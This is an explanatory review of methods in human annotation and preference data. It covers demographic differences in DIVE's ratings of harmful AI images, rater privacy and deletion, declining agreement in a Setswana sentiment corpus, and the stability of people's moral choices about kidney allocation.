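The Human Evaluation Datasheet describes the raters in an experiment collectively. To find out whether some raters judged differently from others, an analyst needs facts about each rater, linked to that rater's judgments. Google's DIVE dataset (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) contains ratings of how harmful people found 1,000 AI-generated images, and links each rating to the rater's ethnicity, age group and gender. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, describe how they collected the ratings and where the groups differed.

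### Who rated what

Each item pairs a text prompt with the image a model generated from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that lead to unsafe images. One prompt asks for "a group of typical scientists", and any harm would come from who appears in the image. Of the pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 concern sexually explicit content and 250 concern violence.

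Every pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from "policy raters" trained in safety guidelines. Rastogi and colleagues favored pairs on which these six disagreed. Pairs with two to four "unsafe" verdicts make up 53% of DIVE but about 17% of the original collection. DIVE therefore cannot show how often people disagree about ordinary AI images.

The researchers recruited new raters through Prolific, an online platform that supplies study participants. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of five ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders. After they excluded careless raters, 637 remained. These raters gave 31,980 responses, about 50 each. Every pair has around 32 responses, from people in 20 to 30 of the combinations.

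DIVE's predecessor, DICES, has the 350 conversations that every rater judged and another 990 divided among 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. DIVE's raters have fewer items in common. Two people from different combinations rated only two or three of the same pairs on average, which is enough to compare groups but not individuals.

DIVE raters scored each pair from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm and add a free-text comment. The dataset includes 5,372 of these comments. An earlier analysis, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), used raters' written explanations to find out why groups saw different harms. Overall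 agreement between raters was only 0.24 after correction for chance.

Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists the published fields, which include a code number for each rater, the time each judgment began and how long it took. They do not include the model that generated each image or the version of the instructions. The file also contains the ratings of 70 people whose work the researchers rejected, so others can check whether the exclusions affected the results. The card's example timestamp is from July 2024, a year before the paper's date, which matters when comparing DIVE with a later collection.

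### Where the groups differed

A single safety score for each image would hide differences between groups of raters. Women gave an average score of 1.08 for harm to themselves, and men gave 0.85. The largest gap was between Black raters, at 1.20, and White raters, at 0.77. Both gaps narrowed when raters estimated harm to others. The three age groups had almost identical averages.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher score than a rater from another. They compared people who matched on the other two traits and had judged images on the same topic. A probability of 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black against White raters, 0.55 for women against men, and 0.503 for the youngest against the oldest. They found all three differences statistically significant, although the last is negligible. In describing the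 test, they mention no adjustment for each person supplying about 50 responses, so the test may overstate the certainty of the results.

Another measure is agreement within a group divided by the group's agreement with outsiders. This ratio was highest for Black raters aged 18 to 27 (0.326 / 0.235 ≈ 1.38), then for Black raters aged 28 to 43 (1.29). These were the only 2 of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity with a significant result after correction for multiple comparisons, and no combination of gender with age or with ethnicity had one. The evidence that narrower groups share a more distinct view therefore comes mostly from younger Black raters. Even they agreed little with one another, so a rater's group is a weak predictor of that rater's verdict.

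These differences could still affect an evaluation with a small panel. The researchers repeatedly drew five responses from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 images in the bias category (about 5% to 6%) that the others passed.

Policy raters also missed many bias images that the larger pool considered harmful. The cause is unclear because nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics. Their training may have led them to overlook some harms, or people from their backgrounds may be less likely to notice those harms.

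### Recomputing consensus for another population

Equal recruitment makes groups easier to compare, but the resulting average does not describe any real population. An analyst can correct this by choosing a weight for each group:

overall figure = Σ (group's weight × group's figure)

The weights add up to 1. In DIVE, each ethnic group has a weight of about one fifth, and the average score for harm to oneself is 0.96. If the weights instead match a population that is 60% White and 10% each of the other four groups, the average of the same ratings is 0.87.

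Weights are especially useful when the mix of raters changes between two collections. Suppose group A calls 30% of images harmful and group B calls 50% harmful. The table shows 1,000 judgments from 2026 and two possible results for 2028.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall, as collected | Overall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 800 judgments, 30% harmful | 200 judgments, 50% harmful | 34% | 40% |
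| 2028, same opinions | 400 judgments, 30% harmful | 600 judgments, 50% harmful | 42% | 40% |
| 2028, group B more lenient | 400 judgments, 30% harmful | 600 judgments, 40% harmful | 36% | 35% |

In the second row, the overall figure rises by eight points only because group B supplies more of the judgments. A two-proportion test on the totals gives z ≈ 3.7, so an analyst who looked only at them would report a significant change in opinion. With fixed weights, the figure stays at 40%. In the third row, group B has become more lenient and nobody has become stricter, yet the unweighted figure is higher than in 2026. The weighted figure correctly falls from 40% to 35%.

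Any fixed weights remove the effect of a changing mix, but the choice of weights affects how large a real change appears. With weights of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the fall in the third row is two points instead of five. Analysts should therefore publish the weights and each group's figures.

Weighting cannot make up for a missing group, and it makes the result less certain when a group is small. If group B supplied only 20 of 1,000 judgments but counted for half of the overall figure, the standard error of that figure would be about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without weighting. Weighting also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. DIVE's recruits had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content, so the dataset has no ratings from people who avoid such images. To learn whether the same people have changed their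 minds, researchers need repeated judgments over time, such as those in Chatbot Arena's voting log.

### How raters use the scale

Group averages are hard to interpret if people use the scale differently. One person may reserve a 4 for extreme violence while another gives every objectionable image a 4. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested how raters' scores respond to severity, using a separate "safe" or "unsafe" verdict as the reference. Their first measure concerns *ordering*, whether the share of images that the reference calls unsafe rises with each step up the scale. The second concerns *discrimination*, the chance that an unsafe image gets a higher score than a safe one:

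discrimination = Σ P(score = s | unsafe) × P(score < s | safe)

The sum runs over all scores s. Suppose that, according to the reference, 10% of the images a group scores 0 are unsafe, as are 30% of those it scores 1, 2 or 3, and 70% of those it scores 4. The group's scores separate the extremes, but the difference between a 1 and a 3 does not reflect a difference in severity as the reference defines it.

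When the policy raters' verdicts were the reference, combinations that included East Asian or Latinx raters had the weakest ordering, although their discrimination was similar to that of other groups. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, combinations that included Black raters scored lowest on both measures. A group can therefore score low because it disagrees with the reference, even if its members use the scale carefully. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the policy guidelines may reflect the concerns of marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment.

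They warn against using these measures to exclude groups, but suggest selecting the most responsive raters within every group when the aim is to improve training based on guidelines. All groups would still be represented, while the selection would favor members who agree with the reference, which could remove some of the differences DIVE was designed to capture.

### How much demographics explain

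Pei and Jurgens (2023) found a different pattern in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. They had 262 Americans rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With other traits held constant, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters did. Men and women did not differ significantly. In DIVE, ratings differed by gender but hardly by age. The two studies used different material and also grouped ages differently. DIVE puts everyone aged 44 or over together, which could hide a difference that appears only after 60.

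Some studies find that raters' demographics have little effect on their ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics were strongly related to ratings of toxic comments but only weakly related to ratings in DICES. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that group traits matter most for socially sensitive questions and do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging word similarity.

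In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two actions in 2,262 everyday dilemmas. They report that support for actions showing empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotional control was stable across nationality, age and gender. For example, women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap between the main age groups was on empathy, with 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54. Most raters were from the United States or the United Kingdom. Groups with similar averages could still have made opposite choices in particular dilemmas, but each dilemma had only ten raters, too few to compare groups.

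These findings are compatible, because group averages can differ even when most of the variation is between members of the same group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring a person's view from their group's average. Demographics are useful for reweighting if group averages differ, but much less useful for predicting what a particular rater will say. Collecting them also burdens the raters.

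### The case for recording less

The most direct risk is that someone could identify a rater. DIVE's main file lists three traits for each rater, and about 21 raters share each combination. A second file adds country of birth, country of residence, nationality and employment status. If those 21 raters were spread evenly over five countries of birth and four types of employment, there would be about one person in each combination of the two. An acquaintance who knew that this person had taken part could then read all of their ratings and comments.

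The measured risk of identifying participants can be small. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) found 2 potentially identifiable people among 3,662 participants in eight brain-imaging datasets. That rate does not directly apply to DIVE, because the risk depends on which traits a dataset includes and how rare they are.

Google states that DIVE contains no private or personal data. But Prolific tells researchers in *Participants' personal data* that its participant information is still personal data under UK law, even when people are identified only by a code. DIVE replaces Prolific's codes with new ones, which makes raters harder to trace, but any rare combination of traits remains in the data and could still identify a rater.

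The categories may also represent people's views poorly. DIVE's "East Asian" group includes raters recruited from Prolific's "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" categories, and its "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asian raters. A finding about either group therefore covers people with very different backgrounds. More detailed categories would describe raters better but make them easier to identify.

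A third problem is consent to later uses. The DICES consent form allowed Google to share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", so raters who signed it could hardly foresee every future use. Rastogi and colleagues report that DIVE's raters agreed to the use of their data for research, but the dataset's license also permits commercial use. Pei and Jurgens took more care over demographic data. Prolific had already supplied some of it, but they asked participants again after the task, explained why they wanted it, and let them decline to answer. More than 95% filled in the questionnaire.

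Researchers can reduce these risks without discarding individual judgments. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* recommends releasing each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, with demographics where this can be done responsibly. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), which introduced a dataset of judgments about faces, replaced the recruitment platform's identifiers with random ones and obtained consent to publish demographics. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual medical annotations is usually low risk if identifiers are random, timestamps are imprecise and the release agreement forbids misuse. That argument applies less well to DIVE, whose raters are members of the public and whose timestamps are precise to the second. The month of each rating and the time it took would be enough for most studies of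 changing consensus.

Another option is to control access. Google provides DIVE's images only on request, and it could do the same with the file of additional rater traits. Researchers can also collect less data. The DICES survey asked about sexual orientation, transgender identity and disability, none of which are in the published list of fields. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that answers about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings and less invasive than extensive demographic questions. But those answers would not help an analyst match the mix of raters to a census, so the choice of questions depends on the planned analysis.

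### Deleting a rater from a permanent record

According to Prolific's *Data protection and privacy*, participants can withdraw consent for sensitive details such as ethnicity and remove them at any time. But Prolific explains elsewhere that the demographic file a researcher downloads is a snapshot from the time of the study, and it makes the researcher responsible for deleting data in line with the law. Some traits in DIVE have the value "DATA_EXPIRED", which the dataset card does not define, so users cannot tell whether a rater withdrew the answer or it went out of date.

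The DICES consent form let raters request deletion by email if they gave enough detail for Google to find their data. It also let Google keep data that did not identify them. The UK Department for Education's guidance for user research, *What to do if a participant withdraws consent*, is stricter. Staff must delete raw data that they have not yet analyzed and anonymized, and may not anonymize it to keep it. They keep the correspondence about the withdrawal.

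Deleting a rater's responses conflicts with the purpose of an audit trail. In DIVE, each image received, on average, only slightly more than one response from raters with each combination of traits, so removing one person would erase that combination's only response to many of the roughly 50 images the person judged. Anyone who later recalculated the published group results would get slightly different figures. Deletion also does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

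A partial solution is to issue a new version of the dataset and log the date and the number of judgments removed, without saying whose they were. Keeping the old totals for each image would reveal the removed judgments. If 16 of 32 raters had called an image harmful before the deletion and 15 of 31 did afterward, anyone could tell that the removed rater had called it harmful. The log can safely keep rounded results for the whole dataset, which let an outsider check the main finding but not every label behind it. Researchers can tell raters before they start that deletion will work this way and may not reach copies already in circulation.

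## A Setswana sentiment dataset: falling agreement during one labelling project

A rater's background changes little during a project, but their care and standards may change from week to week. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, could look for such changes because their software recorded the time of every label. Three people labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language with about 8 million speakers, mainly in South Africa and Botswana. They agreed well overall, but much less at the end of the project than at the start.

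The raters were undergraduate students of African languages and native speakers of Setswana. They labeled each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After 65 training tweets, which they discussed, they worked through seven batches of 500. (The study counts the training tweets as an eighth batch.)

All three raters labeled every batch, so a change of raters cannot explain the decline in agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), by contrast, agreement dropped in the round when a new rater joined. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning raters.

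### Free-marginal kappa

Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with *free-marginal kappa*. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it ignores how often raters use each label and assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to choose any of them:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of labels and P is the share of rater pairs that agree. Three raters form three pairs per tweet, so a tweet contributes 1 to the average if all three agree, 1/3 if only two agree, and 0 if all differ.

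With five labels, chance agreement is 1/5, so the overall kappa of 0.757 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.757 ≈ 81%.

The result depends on how many labels the analyst counts. Very few tweets ended up as mixed or indeterminate, so the raters were mostly choosing among three labels. With k = 3, chance agreement is one third, and the same 81% gives a kappa of only 0.71. The study calls its overall figure "excellent" because it exceeds a conventional threshold of 0.75, but the three-label figure falls below that threshold.

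### How the overall figure hid the decline

Kappa fell from 0.92 in Batch 1 to 0.60 in Batch 7, and raw agreement fell from 94% to 68%. The largest drop in kappa was from 0.82 in Batch 4 to 0.64 in Batch 5.

This kappa makes the same allowance for chance in every batch, so the overall kappa is the average of the batch kappas, weighted by batch size. Two very different projects can therefore have the same overall kappa. The table shows raw agreement in three equal batches, with kappa for five labels in brackets.

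| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady project | 81% (0.76) | 81% (0.76) | 81% (0.76) | 81% (0.76) |
| Declining project | 94% (0.93) | 81% (0.76) | 68% (0.60) | 81% (0.76) |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that every dataset paper report agreement by batch, which would show rises in agreement as well as falls. In *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (2025), agreement among five raters did not obviously improve during training, which suggested that they had finished learning the task, but it rose during the main project.

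### Where the raters disagreed and how they worked

To find the cause of the decline, Abdulmumin and colleagues first examined which labels the raters confused. In 1,448 cases, about 70% of all disagreements, one rater in a pair chose "negative" and the other "neutral". Disagreements between "positive" and "neutral" were less than a third as common. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and explicit criticism was negative. Setswana political commentary is often ironic or indirect, so careful raters can disagree about which rule applies.

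The study is inconsistent about how this confusion changed. According to its discussion, agreement fell late in the project because confusion increased between all pairs of labels. In its charts, however, negative/neutral conflicts increased in later batches, while conflicts involving "mixed" or "indeterminate" remained negligible. The charts also use raw counts from about 1,565 early tweets and 2,000 later ones, so part of the increase comes from the larger number of tweets.

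The researchers next looked for "autopilot" behavior, in which a rater keeps giving the same label without much thought. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 by Batches 6 and 7. The increase was clearest for two of the three raters, who also produced more runs of at least five labels.

Runs also occur by chance, especially when one label is common. If labels came in random order, the average run would be:

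mean run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label. The final labels were about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of about 1.6. A careful rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.85. The longer runs may therefore mean that a rater had started to use one label more often, or that a batch contained more tweets of one kind. An analyst could check by shuffling each rater's labels within a batch many times and comparing the real runs with the shuffled ones.

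Even if runs of the same label were longer than expected by chance, that would not prove inattention. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found that giving a label can make a rater either more or less likely to give it again to the next item.

Faster labelling doesn't explain the fall in agreement well. The median time between a rater's labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by Batch 6. But the raters sped up most between Batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable, and their pace had leveled off before agreement dropped sharply in Batch 5. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

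Language and length, two measures of a tweet's difficulty, explained little either. Kappa was 0.757 both for tweets that software identified as most likely Setswana and for those it considered more likely to be in another language. It was slightly lower for the longest tweets (0.73) than for the shortest (0.77). Neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism, which made negative tweets hard to distinguish from neutral ones, so Abdulmumin and colleagues go too far in concluding that the problem lay with the raters' work rather than with the tweets.

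### The time between the first and last label

The strongest pattern concerned the time between the first and last rater's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour–1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The last group contains 60.3% of the dataset. The average gap was less than a day in Batches 1 and 2 but more than 20 days in Batch 7. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in online sessions.

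They also compared the dates with the university calendar. Batches 1 to 3 fell during normal lectures, Batch 5 coincided with deadlines and tests at the end of a term, and Batch 7 overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Academic pressure may have led the students to spread their work over more days. It may also have left them more tired or less careful. If so, the long gaps would accompany low agreement without causing it.

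The timing of the decline also suggests that the gap does not fully explain it. The raters completed Batch 5 between 10 and 18 April, so no gap in that batch could exceed nine days. Yet kappa had already dropped 18 points between Batches 4 and 5, and it fell only 4 more by Batch 7, despite much longer gaps. Kappa was also the same for gaps of minutes and gaps of hours, although only 120 tweets had a gap of 1 to 60 minutes.

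The 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task with such an ambiguous boundary. The timing is also odd, because 901 tweets had a gap of under a minute and only 120 had a gap of 1 to 60 minutes. If two people start together but take 15 and 16 seconds per tweet, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. The three raters probably had to coordinate their pace or repeatedly restart together to stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets.

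Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the labeling as independent. The raters could not see one another's labels, but they could still have talked to each other. If they discussed tweets during shared sessions, the early agreement was inflated, and the later figures may be closer to what independent raters would achieve. Online group sessions might then raise kappa without improving the labels. Without the 901 tweets that were labeled almost simultaneously, the overall kappa would be about 0.68.

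### Records and experiments that could separate the causes

An analyst could test some of this without collecting new labels. The public version of the dataset, Data Science for Social Impact's *setswana-sentiment*, covers 3,555 tweets and includes metadata for each rater. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would reduce the influence of the academic calendar. The timestamps might also reveal contact between raters. If all three often paused at the same tweet before giving the same label, they may have discussed it.

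Testing other explanations requires further records, such as when each rater took breaks, what other deadlines they had, and whether they worked together. The table lists results that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Agreement falls late in long sessions and recovers after breaks |
| Outside workload | Agreement falls in deadline weeks, even for tweets with short gaps |
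| Standards that vary from day to day | Raters working apart agree more within the same hour than on different days |
| Contact between raters | Only raters in shared sessions reach a kappa near 0.98 |
| Harder tweets | New raters also agree less on tweets from the later batches |

An experiment could separate the effect of timing from that of contact between raters. Each week, researchers would randomly divide new tweets into three groups. Raters would label the first group in the same hour but in separate places and in different orders, the second in a shared session, and the third on different days without contact. If only the shared session produced very high agreement, contact would be the likely cause. If raters working separately also agreed more in the same hour than on different days, timing would matter too.

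Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend starting each batch with the same few training tweets as anchor items.

Other projects provide some evidence for both fatigue and shifting standards. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) reports that agreement on one task rose until the middle of a batch and dipped near the end, probably because the raters were tired. Fatigue is easier to study when the correct answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual raters through image-labeling sessions. One rater's accuracy rose early, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell and partly recovered.

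A rater's standards can also shift between sessions rather than gradually. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked examples of antithesis in research papers as annoying or not, in random order. One rater marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labeled on a different day. That rater's rate was flat within each batch, whereas fatigue would more likely have changed it within a batch.

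### When rising agreement means learning or convergence

Agreement does not always fall during a long project. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen were non-experts (adolescents, parents and teachers). Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

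The researchers used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two people choose overlapping sets of techniques. Between the first and last rounds, agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and barely changed among non-experts (0.290 to 0.286). The overall change, from 0.319 to 0.327, was not statistically significant. The expert result is especially uncertain because each dialogue had one rater from each group, and so only two experts.

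Even a clear increase in agreement could come from either learning or *convergence* without learning. Suppose two raters disagree about whether certain compliments count as flattery. Their agreement rises and their labels improve if both learn to apply the definition correctly, but agreement may rise just as much, while the labels get worse, if both start calling every compliment flattery.

Some of the results suggest that raters learned with practice. Experts named an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue in the last round, up from 2.28, while the average for non-experts barely changed. Raters' written descriptions also tended to become more detailed. Raters became faster and more confident, but habit could equally explain that. Markiewicz and colleagues held a session to answer questions after the first round, so practice may not explain all of the change.

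They then tested whether the later labels were more useful to AI models. A model's answers overlapped slightly more with the human labels when it was given 30 examples from the last round (a score of 0.536) than when it was given 30 from the first (0.521). But the same raters had produced those human labels during the main round, so a model could score higher by picking up the group's shared habits, even if those habits were wrong.

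Agreement can also rise because researchers change the instructions. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three raters looked for arguments with unstated parts. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three training sets as the researchers refined the guidelines. Some of that gain may have come from a narrower task rather than better judgment.

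The choice of items can also create an apparent gain. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had two raters score 250 texts again after four months. The correlation between the two raters was 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). This may not reflect real convergence, because the researchers had chosen 220 of the texts for the large differences between their first scores. Some of those differences were probably accidental and would shrink on a second attempt. On the full set of 1,000 texts, the same two raters' first scores had a correlation of 0.627.

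Separating learning from convergence requires a comparison with raters outside the group. Researchers could train new raters with the same guidelines and have them label the same items without seeing the earlier labels. If the original group's later labels matched the new raters' labels better than its early ones did, learning would be the more likely explanation. Without such a comparison, even stable agreement can be misleading. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) notes that if two reviewers' standards drift in the same way, the result looks exactly like a change in the AI system they are reviewing.

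## Kidney allocation choices: telling changed views from noise

The three Setswana raters judged each tweet only once, so nobody can tell whether any of them would have chosen the same label a week later. Researchers can only find that out by asking the same person the same question more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with a difficult moral choice about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers collect choices like these to build AI systems that reflect people's moral views, and they usually ask each question once.

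Members of the public took part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and made 60 comparisons in each. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past serious crimes. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions with valid answers. People who return for several sessions and pass attention checks are probably more careful than average, so an ordinary online panel may be less consistent.

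Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that participants would be less likely to recognize a repeat. They also made some of the six harder than others. In one easy comparison, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the other seven facts favored the second patient. In one hard comparison, four facts favored each patient.

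### How often people changed their answers

*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match that person's most common answer:

response stability = times the person gave their most common answer / times the person saw the comparison

One sentence in the paper describes the opposite share, but the formula and the stated range of 0.5 to 1 fit this definition. Someone who completes all five sessions sees each repeated comparison ten times. If they choose patient A eight times and patient B twice, their response stability is 0.8 and their instability is 20%.

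Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lower for the two easy ones. To measure how difficult a comparison was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues used that person's answers to the non-repeated comparisons to estimate how much weight they gave each fact:

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

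People changed their answers more often on comparisons that were close calls for them, meaning those with a sum near zero. Those who weighed many facts also gave less stable answers than those who relied on a few, and slower answers were associated with slightly lower stability.

Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. The effect of difficulty does not show this, because noise alone would also make answers less consistent in harder cases. According to the formula, a person whose weights never change chooses A about 95% of the time when the sum is 3, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5. If that person answered the same question twice, the two answers would differ 9% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

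An earlier and smaller kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of close calls. It analyzed 52 people in the larger of its two experiments, which ran for up to ten sessions. Stability was at least 99% in cases where nearly everyone chose the same patient and 86% to 88% in three disputed cases. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. Rushing or pressing the wrong button is therefore unlikely to explain most of the instability, and hesitation between two nearly equal options fits better.

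### Repeats within a session and the noise floor

Response stability does not depend on the order in which a person gave their answers. The table shows two invented participants who each chose patient B six times out of ten.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability | Sessions with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed once | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | B, B | 0.6 | 0 of 5 |
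| Wavered throughout | A, B | B, A | B, B | A, B | B, A | 0.6 | 4 of 5 |

The first participant seems to have changed their mind after the second session, while the second participant never settled on an answer. Only comparing the pairs of answers within each session clearly distinguishes the two cases.

In *MARTER*, a paper on choices between gambles, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) explain how to use such pairs. They assume that a person's true preference stays the same during one short session, so a reversal within the session must be an error, such as misreading a number. Repeats within a session can thus be used to estimate the noise. A reversal between sessions may also reflect a changed preference.

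Suppose a person slips on a share e of two-option questions, and each slip is independent of the others. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

chance of different answers = 2e(1 − e)

With a slip rate of 5%, a person's two answers to the same question would differ 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time even if their view hadn't changed. Only a rate above this *noise floor* suggests drift.

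An analyst can go further and estimate how often views really changed. If r is the share of pairs that differ within a session and d is the share that differ between two sessions, then:

share of views that changed = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

If answers differ 9.5% of the time within sessions and 18% of the time between them, the estimated rate of real change is 0.085 / 0.81, or about 10.5%. Subtracting the within-session rate from the between-session rate would give 8.5%, which is too low because a slip sometimes hides a real change.

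If participants remember their first answers and copy them, the calculated noise floor will be too low and ordinary noise will look like drift. The floor will be too high if a session is so long that people get tired or start to reconsider.

Keswani and colleagues collected the pairs needed for this calculation but pooled all of a person's answers and reported no separate rate for reversals within a session. Their instability figures of 6% to 20% therefore mix slips, hesitation and real changes of view. Instability here means the share of answers that differ from a person's usual choice, so it should be compared with the 5% slip rate rather than the 9.5% floor. For the easiest comparisons, a slip rate of about 6% could account for all of the instability.

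Change above the floor may still be temporary. A participant who has just visited a sick relative might favor the patient with less time left in both answers that day, then return to their usual view by the next session. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, distinguish people whose answers vary temporarily around a fixed baseline from people who durably update their views. Telling them apart requires at least three occasions. If the temporary influences pass quickly, answers from the first and fifth sessions should differ about as often as answers from the first and second. If changes last and accumulate, answers further apart should differ more.

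### Changes in how people weighed the facts

The repeated comparisons cover only six cases. To look for broader changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. *Model stability* is the agreement between the predictions of two sessions' models, corrected for chance as in kappa.

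Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12, so the time gap accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in rank. The calculation pools pairs of sessions from everyone, so part of the decline could come from differences between people who returned quickly and people who took longer.

A model fitted to 60 answers is also imprecise. To measure this imprecision, Boerstler and colleagues created a perfectly consistent artificial participant by applying a fixed set of rules to the comparisons their real participants had seen. Models fitted to different sessions of the artificial answers agreed on only 88.6% of comparisons. For real people, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6%, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. More than half of the disagreement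 between a real person's sessions (11.4 of 20.4 percentage points) could therefore arise without any change of view, although real people's rules may be harder or easier to recover than the artificial ones.

This imprecision alone would not make agreement fall over time, because every session has the same number of comparisons. The decline that Keswani and colleagues found is therefore modest evidence that some people changed how they weighed the facts.

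They then divided participants at the median on both measures. On both, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable, with about 100 in between. The stable group tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while the unstable group kept using many facts and changing their relative importance. The measure of these changes is a running total, so it rises for anyone whose fitted models differ between sessions. The rise is therefore less informative than the unstable group's high total compared with the others.

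### What instability does to predictions

A system that learns from someone's choices makes more mistakes when that person is inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model that they trained on a pooled half of everyone's answers, but its error rate was higher for every group, including the unstable people.

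These gaps do not show that the training data had gone out of date, because someone who often makes mistakes when choosing is hard to predict even if their views never change. A better test is to train a model on one session and check whether its error rate rises in later ones, since a constant level of noise would not raise it. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, but not on session 2. The model trained on session 4 could be tested only on session 5, so its errors rose within a single sitting, and fatigue could also explain that rise.

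### Self-consistency when people label language

People who label text also contradict themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks and then label them again two weeks later. The tasks were to spot offensive language, classify sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and decide whether an expression refers to something. The raters repeated their own label 74.2% of the time overall, from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for the reference task.

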